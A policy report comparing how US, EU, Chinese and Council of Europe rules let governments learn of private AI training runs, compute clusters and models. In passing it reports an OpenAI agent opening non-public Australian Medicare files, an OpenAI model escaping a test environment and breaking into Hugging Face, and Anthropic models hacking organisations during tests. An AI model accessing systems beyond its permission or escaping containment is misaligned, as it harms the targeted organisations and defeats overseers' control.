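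Warner's other bill, S.5054, would require any data centre that can draw 25 megawatts or more to report its electricity and water use. Colossus draws about twelve times that threshold. The government would publish the reported figures every year, and the bill would override conflicting confidentiality agreements. It would not require owners to count their chips or name their customers, and it would include data centres that have nothing to do with AI. Still, a public list of large sites with their power use would help officials estimate how much computing each could hold.

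King & Spalding thought the bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends. The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November and will take control on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Warner's bills would have to be reintroduced, and Trump could veto them. Two House members, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, have advanced bipartisan proposals on AI transparency and safety standards.

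### Voluntary arrangements with the White House

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to license models or approve them in advance. The disclaimer does not seem to rule out a compulsory survey, which would involve neither licensing nor advance approval.

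On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

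An outside auditor could check a company's records more closely than an official who reads a quarterly form. But the reported terms do not require companies to declare training runs or clusters to the government. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, are not among the six. If a signatory broke the accord, the government could criticise it publicly or withhold contracts, but could not fine it for the breach.

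### The Medicare files

One incident from 2026 illustrates how long voluntary disclosure can take. On 18 June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the incident.

For at least the first six weeks of the delay, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. A duty to report could not have shortened this period, but a rule requiring developers to keep and review records of their agents' actions might have. OpenAI then took between ten and forty days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out.

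A legal deadline could have shortened the second part. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by early September at the latest, if the law had been in force and had applied to the incident. California's 15-day deadline would have passed before 10 September unless OpenAI had learned of the incident in the last week of August. But California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. An agent that read confidential files and physically harmed nobody probably falls outside it. Any report would also have gone to an office in California that had no duty to tell Australia.

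OpenAI disclosed the incident, so voluntary disclosure can produce information that the law might not have required. We can't tell from one case how often companies stay silent. But an international agreement would need incident reports to arrive while other governments could still act on them, and here the affected government waited twelve weeks for the report.

### What Washington could declare today

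Suppose the United States had to declare every private training run and cluster above the thresholds in Biden's order, using only the information it now receives.

| Source | What it could contribute | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| State filings | Which large developers have published safety plans, their released models and some incidents | Training runs and clusters |
| Export licences | Advanced chips going to foreign sites that need a licence | Chips installed in the United States |
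| Government contracts | Systems that federal agencies buy or pay for | Work for the company itself or for other customers |
| Voluntary agreements | Models that developers submit for testing | Models they keep back, and companies that do not take part |

Export licences could give the government more information than they probably do. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions for trusted data-centre operators seeking to ship advanced chips abroad more freely. Twice a year, an operator would have to count its chips at each facility, including those of its parent and subsidiary companies. It would also have to keep records for five years and let the bureau audit them, or risk losing its trusted status. An American operator had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, so its figures would have had to cover American sites too. In May 2025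 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the wider export rule containing these conditions, so they are better evidence of what a government can ask for in return for a licence than of what it now knows.

The US government could truthfully name the main developers and describe the models they have released. It could list the largest data centres that companies have announced or that officials can identify from public records, and estimate their size. It could also declare the AI systems it funds and any test results that developers had agreed to share.

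Washington could not truthfully state that the list was complete. It has no regular source of information on training runs now under way, models that companies use only internally, or which customers are training what on rented clusters. Intelligence agencies may know some of this, but a government would hesitate to put their findings in a declaration that other countries will read. Washington also could not write "Nothing to Declare" for a company just because it had volunteered nothing.

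Under a firm duty, the United States would be in breach as soon as another government identified a large cluster missing from the list, whereas under a best-effort duty it would have to explain why it had not asked. It could not easily claim, as Germany did about private nuclear research in the 1990s, that the information was out of reach. In 2024, Commerce had put compulsory questions to the leading developers within three months, and it expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. The law it used is still in force, at least until 11 December.

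## The European Union's notification duty for large AI models

The European Union's AI Act requires private developers to report their largest models to the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of a model passing a set amount of training computation. The duty falls on the company, so governments do not have to find the information themselves. Because the Act is an EU regulation, it binds companies without each member state having to pass its own law, the step that delayed the American chemical declarations. However, the duty covers only models that are on the EU market or meant for it.

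The Commission's AI Office administers these rules. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

### Which models a company must notify

The rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only play chess falls outside the rules, however much computation its training took. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will follow them when enforcing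 the AI Act unless the EU's Court of Justice interprets the Act differently.

The duty to notify covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Under *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, so a company that trains very efficiently may still come under the rules.

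The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will. A company has to reserve chips long before a run of this size, so the Commission expects it to estimate the total computation before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks begin then. If it is lower, the company must track its computation and notify the Commission if the total later looks likely to pass the threshold.

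The notification can be short. The company must give the estimated computation to two significant figures and explain how it calculated the estimate. The guidelines do not require the location of the chips or the name of their owner.

### A training run that crosses the threshold

Suppose a Canadian company that sells AI services in Europe decides on 1 March 2027 to train a new language model for its customers. It reserves 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days from 1 April. The guidelines offer this formula for the total computation:

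C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, here 10,000, and L is the length of the run in seconds, about 5.2 million. H is the peak speed of each chip, which the guidelines put at 989 trillion operations a second for an H100. U is the share of that speed the company expects to achieve, which is 50 per cent in the guidelines' examples. The total is about 2.6 × 10^25 operations.

The company can check this figure against the design of the model. For many language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the fragments of text used in training. With 200 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens, this gives 2.5 × 10^25, which is close enough to the company's figure.

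The company therefore knows on 1 March that it will pass the threshold, and it must notify the Commission by 15 March. Training has not yet begun, and the run will not reach 10^25 operations until about 24 April.

When it notifies the Commission, the company may argue that the model will not be among the most advanced and so does not belong in the systemic-risk group. It must supply evidence, such as expected scores on standard tests, and the stricter duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. The company cannot rely on its safety measures to make this case, because the Commission treats them as part of what the law requires.

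A smaller run could also pass the threshold later. If the company had planned for 8 × 10^24 operations, it would have had nothing to notify at first. Suppose it then uses an older model to write private training examples, producing a hundred answers to each question and keeping the best ten. The computation used to produce all hundred answers counts toward the total. If this adds 3 × 10^24 operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25, and the company must notify within two weeks of when it can foresee passing the threshold.

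### What else the Commission can obtain

The European Commission learns from the notification that a model exists and roughly how large it is. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the company keeps most of the details until the Commission asks for them.

| Information | Which models | When the Commission gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of training computation | Those above 10^25 operations | Within two weeks |
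| Technical documentation: design, training process, data, computing resources and energy use | All general-purpose models, except some open-source ones | On request |
| Summary of the content used for training | All general-purpose models | When the company publishes it |
| Reports of serious incidents | Those with systemic risk | Without undue delay |

The open-source exception does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a company cannot avoid the documentation by giving a frontier model away.

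Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, according to *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq. Article 93 lets it require the company to reduce a risk or recall the model from the market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

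The power to force a model off the market may matter more than the fines, because a developer can budget for a fine but would lose its European income from a withdrawn model. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) cites Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a single payment.

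This gives the EU influence over companies whose computers it has no right to inspect. The Commission can ask an American or Chinese company about a training run in its home country because the company wants European customers. A foreign developer must also appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market there, unless the model qualifies for the open-source exception. The arrangement works only while the company values European sales more than secrecy.

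The Commission also has some independent sources of information. Employees and contractors of model developers can send anonymous reports through a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain if they suspect that its developer has broken the rules. The general complaints tool for the public does not cover these duties.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company that does not sign must instead explain how it complies, and the Commission warns that such a company may receive more questions and more requests to evaluate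 its models.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers three weeks after its powers took effect. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

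According to Mondaq, the requests came in two sets. One asked about safety and security, including outside testing and developers' monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report from October, instead describes more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, answering questions about safety and security. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is hard to say which account is right.

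The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which raises some doubt about whether companies had to answer. Mondaq says a company need not answer a simple request about an AI system (a finished product such as a chatbot), though it can be fined for a misleading reply. But it says requests about the underlying models can require a company to provide documents. The August requests concerned models, so a company that ignored one would take a considerable risk.

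By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. A request does not mean the company has broken the law, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a recall since. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that critics within Europe said enforcement was too slow and had too few resources. Four months is a short time to judge a new regulator, especially one that says it will begin with cooperation.

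The number of notified models does not appear to be public. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but the Commission does not seem to have done so yet. Without the list, an outsider who suspects that a company has failed to notify the Commission of a model cannot check. The OPCW, by contrast, publicly names the governments that sent their chemical declarations late.

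How quickly the Commission hears of incidents is also disputed. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had hacked three organisations during security tests. Commission officials said the next day that both companies had told them before the public found out, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

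*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. The officials were better placed than Benifei to know what the companies had told the Commission. But their statement does not specify whether the warning came days or hours before the announcement, a difference that would matter a lot to anyone trying to contain an attack.

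### Models that stay outside the EU market

The Act applies when a company places a model "on the market", which means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. Selling online access counts, as does offering a free download or a chatbot that runs on the model. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

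Suppose an American developer trains a model with 10^26 operations and uses it only to help its own researchers design better models. The company has no European customers for the model and doesn't plan to find any. The plain wording of the Act probably doesn't require the company to notify anyone about the model, even though its training compute is ten times the threshold and it may be the most capable model in the world.

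There are two arguments against this conclusion. First, the guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. If the internal model wrote most of the code for a chatbot that Europeans use, the Commission might call it essential. Second, the Act's preamble exempts models that a company uses for purely internal purposes, but the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk.

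Neither argument would easily extend the duty to a model that the company keeps inside its offices in California. A preamble helps a court interpret the articles but does not normally create a duty that they leave out, and the articles tie the duty to the EU market. The Commission could try to enforce a wider reading against a company with other business in Europe, but it would have much less leverage over a company with none.

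The guidelines expect early notification from developers who are training a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. This leaves a further gap, because a developer that has not yet decided whether to release its model in Europe could use it internally for six months and notify the Commission only when it chooses to sell. If a developer clearly excludes Europe and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, the guidelines make that second company responsible.

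An international agreement could close these gaps by making the training run trigger the duty, as Biden's order did, and having the country where the company or the cluster is based collect the report. The EU has few leading developers of its own, so it had more reason to tie the duty to its market.

### What a compute threshold misses

The Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, published an outside study of the threshold, *Training Compute Thresholds*. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider computation the best available sign, before testing, of what a model will be able to do. A company can estimate it in advance, and a cloud provider can potentially check the figure without seeing the company's secrets. Computation also tracks cost, so the threshold mostly applies to companies that can afford to comply.

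They suggest using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. A fixed threshold becomes less suited to this as companies acquire more chips. Epoch AI has estimated how many chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If Anthropic had devoted all of them to one training run, at the efficiency in the Canadian example, the run would have passed 10^25 operations in less than five hours. The European Commission says the threshold is under review.

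Computation has also become a less reliable guide to a model's ability, and raising the threshold would not solve that. Erben and colleagues explain that most gains used to come from one long phase of initial training. Newer models also improve by spending more computation on each answer, after training has ended. Others learn from text that AI systems wrote, or by practising against themselves. Frequent updates make it harder to say where one model ends and the next begins.

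The Commission's counting rules leave out some work that makes models better. In distillation, a company trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the computation used to train the large one does not count. A company could use 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model that it never releases and 2 × 10^24 to train a smaller copy that it sells in Europe, and the copy would be well below the threshold. Companies also do not have to count experiments that taught their researchers how to train models with less computation. The exclusions have practical reasons, since nobody could trace every past experiment that influenced a model, but they favour companies with large research budgets. The main remedy is the Commission's power to designate smaller models, which depends on the Commission finding out what those models can do.

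The guidelines also allow the estimate to be imprecise, as long as the company, in its "best judgement", thinks it is accurate to within 30 per cent. A company that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 operations might actually use 1.17 × 10^25. So although the duty to notify is firm, whether it applies can depend on a best-effort calculation.

Erben and colleagues distinguish between checking a declared figure and finding an undeclared training run. To check a figure, a regulator can compare an estimate based on the chips with one based on the model's design, as in the Canadian example. For finding undeclared runs, they discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. The EU has a whistleblower channel, but the AI Act does not require anyone to report a cluster.

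### Missing reports

The training summaries are the best evidence so far of how well the Act's firm duties work. A year after the duty to publish them began, the AI Office was still asking more than 30 companies for theirs. Some of these companies may not have been in breach, because older models have extra time. Even so, a regulator can face dozens of missing reports in an industry with few large companies. Because the summaries are public, the AI Office could at least see who had failed to produce one, but it would have no such sign that a company had failed to notify it of a training run.

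Governments have missed deadlines under the Act as well. By 2 August 2025, each of the 27 member states had to name a single point of contact for supervising the market. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission of one, according to 高. The national authorities do not supervise general-purpose models, so this did not delay the notifications. But most governments were more than seven months late with a task much simpler than finding a hidden training run.

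A separate law, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, obliges EU member states to require annual reports from the owners and operators of data centres whose installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. Colossus draws about 600 times that much. The reports cover the site's owner, municipality, floor area and energy use, among other things, but not which AI models customers train there.

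A complete set of these reports would include almost every civilian site in the EU that could hold a frontier cluster. But a threshold of 500 kilowatts can also cover a bank or hospital group with a large server room, whose managers may not know that it legally counts as a data centre. An AI agreement could instead set its threshold at tens of megawatts. The authorities would then have far fewer owners to find, and sites of that size are hard to hide from their electricity suppliers.

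## China's filing system for AI companies

China requires a company to file with the state before it offers a chatbot or an image generator to the public, and officials can test the product before it goes online. The government built this system mainly to control what AI products tell Chinese users, so it learns a good deal about public services but much less about training runs, chips or unreleased models.

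The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the system with its provincial offices.

### Two filings for one chatbot

The first filing requirement dates from March 2022, when China began to regulate recommendation algorithms, such as the software that picks the next video in a feed. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". Companies must file within ten working days of launching such a service, giving their name, the type of service and algorithm, and a self-assessment. Rules of January 2023 extended the requirement to services that generate text, voices or images, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun.

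In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) used the registry's instruction manual to work out what companies submit. Companies must name each data set used in training and its source, and upload a security assessment. The public sees only a general page that tells readers little that they couldn't have guessed. Sheehan and Du found no sign that officials receive the code itself.

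Chatbots need a second and harder filing. The pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, describes it from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. The company submits five documents:

- a security self-assessment
- the service agreement
- the rules its staff follow when labelling training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

The company also opens accounts for provincial officials, who try the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) confirms that generative AI products still need both filings, the first with the central regulator and the second with a provincial office.

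Scholars disagree about whether the second filing amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang treats it as registration, while Matt Sheehan points out that officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model. If it is a licence, China would have a firm duty to declare its public chatbots under an AI agreement that copied the Additional Protocol's test of state involvement. The United States does not license chatbots, so it would only have to make its best effort to declare them. China could argue that its officials approve the service, not the research behind it.

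### The official counts

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which run on models already filed, had registered with local offices. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025.

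ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these figures are not counts of models or companies. In the older registry, for instance, Baidu filed its Ernie model once for consumers and again for business customers. The regulator also publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many products are waiting or have been abandoned.

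### Penalties

China's rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures of August 2023, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces in English. Article 21 refers officials to the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The draft included a fine for companies that ignored a correction order, but the final text dropped it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023). Suspension is probably a greater threat than a fine to a company that depends on its chatbot for revenue.

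Officials do enforce the rules. In July 2026 the regulator announced that the first stage of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026). Three months later the two official lists still had only about 2,200 entries combined, so most of the offending products cannot have been on either list. Some may not have needed to file, but many AI products seem to reach the Chinese public without appearing in the state's records.

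### Models that the public never uses

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could train the country's most capable model and use it for a year to speed up its own research without filing anything under these rules.

| What the company does with its model | What it must file |
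|---|---|
| Uses it only for internal research | Nothing under the Interim Measures |
| Offers it to the Chinese public as a chatbot | Both filings, with tests before launch |
| Sells it only to business customers | Unclear; officials have sometimes required the second filing |
| Licenses the weights to a foreign company | An export registration, if the model exceeds a threshold |
| Lets foreign customers use it online while the weights stay in China | No technology export registration |

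The exemption could cover many models. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, and about 45 per cent of them had completed the filing. Some of the others may have been waiting for approval, but academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.

Even for a public chatbot, none of the five documents records the chips or computation used in training. Article 19 lets officials demand explanations of a provider's training data and algorithms, along with "necessary technical, data, and other supports". They could probably use this power to ask how much computation was used to train a public model. The European Union requires companies to report that figure without being asked.

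### The export rules of October 2026

A rule that took effect on 16 October 2026 comes closer to frontier training. China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft was still under consultation in mid-November, but the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) already requires anyone who plans to export a listed technology to register first. The exporter must name the recipient and the country, and describe the technology, its intended use and its expected price.

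The list includes computing clusters and the core technology of large models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model is covered if its training took at least 10^26 operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

The computation threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as in Biden's order, and ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have reached it by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four had more than 2 trillion parameters. Chinese developers can build models of that size with fewer chips by designing them to use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. If an AI agreement used 10^26 operations as its only test, China might truthfully have no released models to declare.

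The registration duty still applies only to transfers abroad, so a company that trains a model above the threshold and keeps it in China has nothing to register. The ministry told reporters that it wanted to learn how much demand there was for such exports, and that exporters must judge for themselves whether the duty applies to them (IT Home, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*).

Other recent rules concern how companies manage AI more than what they declare. In a May 2026 policy, the government told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour, and officials are drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The economic planning agency has promised to speed up work on a general AI law, which could add duties on training.

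### What the state knows about computing power

The government at least has a national total for AI computing capacity. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, puts it at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second. If the figure refers to 16-bit precision, it equals the capacity of roughly 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

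Epoch AI's estimate from chip sales implies that Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Assuming steady growth, the official total would have been about 1.3 million then. The rough agreement could be partly luck, because the official count is national while Epoch AI's covers companies' chips wherever they are. Still, the official total is not obviously implausible.

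A total does not show who owns the chips or what they are used to train, but officials can learn about particular sites in other ways. The state controls the three big telecom operators, which run many data centres and know who their customers are. Large sites also need official approvals before construction, and a national scheme called "East Data, West Computing" steers new ones towards chosen regions. It should therefore be hard to build a frontier cluster in China without some official knowing about it.

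Shanghai learns who is renting chips, and for what purpose, from applications for subsidies. The city helps companies pay for computing power that they rent to develop or run models, under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). A company can apply itself, or the provider of the chips can apply through a platform that the city uses to coordinate computing resources. But the scheme is voluntary and excludes chips rented from an affiliated company, so the applications would not cover a technology group that trains models in its own data centres.

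### The state's power over private companies

This power can extend to companies that have left China. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. China's commerce ministry examined the deal, the economic planning agency led a security review, and the companies had to reverse the sale. The state can presumably also get answers from AI companies that are still in China.

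The state also has influence inside companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1 per cent stake in ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary, with a seat on its board. Company law requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate. A board member or party secretary could pass on news of a large training run, but neither arrangement is a reporting system, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much officials learn this way.

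### Where that power runs out

Some of the computing power Chinese companies use is outside China. A developer can rent chips in another country, and the local owner may be the only one with a full record of what the developer used. The commerce ministry's plan to grant automatic export licences for Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad suggests it expects such centres to matter. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to close a gap in export controls on chips used remotely, as Merits & Tree noted.

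A company with chips smuggled in breach of US export controls has good reason not to put them on any list. The Chinese government may not want to declare them either, if the US government will read the declaration.

Officials also have limited time and expertise. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling to keep up with filings in 2024, when it had approved only 190 models. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms to officials with metaphors and simplified language. Such officials might not notice a misleading account of a training run.

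Local governments compete to get AI companies onto the register. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) credits the city with 30 per cent of the country's registered models. The city also coaches companies individually, which reduced the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This competition helps to make the register complete, but a city that wants its companies to succeed has less reason to ask where their chips came from.

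### Unequal powers under an equal duty

Suppose China and the United States each promise to make every reasonable effort to declare private clusters of more than 100,000 chips, and each leaves one out. The American government explains that the owner never reported the cluster and that Congress had let the relevant law lapse. The Chinese government explains that the company that owns the other cluster never reported it either.

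Many people would find the American explanation easier to believe than China's. Courts consider a state's capabilities when they judge its effort, so the same wording could require more of China than of the United States. Because China can test a chatbot before launch and reverse a foreign takeover, it would struggle to argue that it could not find a large computing cluster. The US government might even assume that China had known about the cluster all along.

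China would have grounds to object, because the same promise would require more of it than of the United States, which could limit its own duty by giving its officials fewer powers. The American excuse is also open to challenge, because a country that lets its power to question companies lapse has arguably not made a reasonable effort.

The Chinese government might also be telling the truth. It has the power to demand information, but it may not have asked for it, and what it receives may be inaccurate. The filing rules were designed for public services, the export registration relies on companies to judge their own case, and a local official who knew about the cluster might not have told the central government. Heavy penalties can also make a company more careful to hide a mistake.

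But even if China truly did not know about the cluster, it could still have failed in its duty to make a reasonable effort. It already receives filings for more than a thousand services and could add questions about the computation used in training and the location of the chips. It could also require filings for large models that companies use only internally. If it had done neither, it might not have made a reasonable effort. If it had done both and the company had lied, China might have met its duty in full, but it would have trouble convincing Washington of that without showing it the questions, the company's answers and what officials did to check them.

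## How signed and proposed AI treaties treat private developers

The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, lets each government choose how to deal with most private companies. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted it in May 2024. The treaty does not require governments to report any company's chips or training runs. Researchers have proposed stricter agreements, but those would work only if someone could find the data centres that a company or its government had not declared.

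### Two duties in the Council of Europe convention

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention treats companies differently depending on whether they act for the state. Each party must apply the whole convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors acting on their behalf. The duty is looser for other private actors. Each party "shall address risks and impacts" from their activities, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024).

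Suppose a company runs an AI system that assesses benefit claims for a ministry, and sells a bank a similar system for assessing loans. The government must apply all the convention's principles, such as transparency and non-discrimination, to the ministry's system. It must also address the risks of the bank's system, but it can decide how. In its official commentary, the Council of Europe (2024) explains that this second duty is binding but does not necessarily require a new law, since administrative or even voluntary measures may be enough.

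Each party can either apply the convention's principles to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". It must explain its choice in a declaration, which it can change at any time. Unlike a nuclear or chemical declaration, this is a statement of policy and need not name any company or data centre.

Like the firm duty in the Additional Protocol, the convention's stricter duty covers work done on the state's behalf. But the Protocol's duty also covers research that the state funds or specifically authorises. Under the convention, a research grant or licence alone would presumably not bring a developer under the stricter duty.

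The convention also has exemptions that matter to frontier developers.

| What the company does | What its government owes under the convention |
|---|---|
| Runs a benefits system for a ministry | The full convention |
| Sells a hiring tool to other companies | Action on the risks, by means the government chooses |
| Builds a system to protect national security | Nothing, though other international law still applies |
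| Develops a model that is not yet available for use | Nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

It is unclear how the last exemption applies to a developer that keeps its best model for its own staff. The model is arguably available for use once hundreds of employees rely on it, but a government that wanted to exempt it could argue that it is still a research project. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap.

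The convention gives states a broad aim for their duty towards private companies and lets them choose the method. This differs somewhat from the best-effort duty in Article 2.b of the Protocol, which specifies the information a state must try to obtain, so others can ask whether it tried hard enough. Under the convention, the United States could, for example, point to the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Other parties could object that an unenforceable accord doesn't serve the convention's purpose, but that would be hard to prove because the commentary accepts voluntary measures.

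### The dispute over private companies

The first published drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention would have applied to both public and private actors, but the negotiators dropped this approach in the July 2023 draft (Stoyanova, 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

American officials wanted the treaty to cover only the public sector. Drawing on interviews, Hoxtell (2025) explains in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that they did not want to get ahead of domestic policy. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only under existing law. Germany had faced a similar difficulty in the 1990s, when it worried about promising nuclear information that its laws gave it no power to collect.

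By early 2024 the talks had stalled. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. They wanted an "opt-in", under which the treaty would cover a country's companies only if its government chose to include them. The EU wanted to cover companies by default and let governments opt out. National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* reports that the EU feared an American exemption would fundamentally weaken the treaty. But the EU also wanted American support because the leading AI companies are in the United States.

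The American trade association SIIA and two other industry groups also urged the US Secretary of State to oppose binding rules for the private sector. They argued that giving regulatory authority to an unelected European body could weaken American leadership in AI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had written to him opposing an exemption for private companies.

The EU could compromise because its own AI Act, then close to adoption, would bind companies that sell in Europe regardless of the treaty's terms. Hoxtell reports that the European Commission and many EU governments preferred a flexible treaty with many members to a strict one with few. The final text requires governments to take some action on private companies, which is more than the American side had wanted, but lets each government choose how.

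*Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report on the nearly final treaty text by a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, calls the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". Private companies develop many of the systems the treaty is about, and countries' choice of methods makes it hard to predict what each has promised. The committee also argued that human rights law already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors. Its rapporteur complained that negotiators had settled the treaty's scope so late that there was no time for proper debate.

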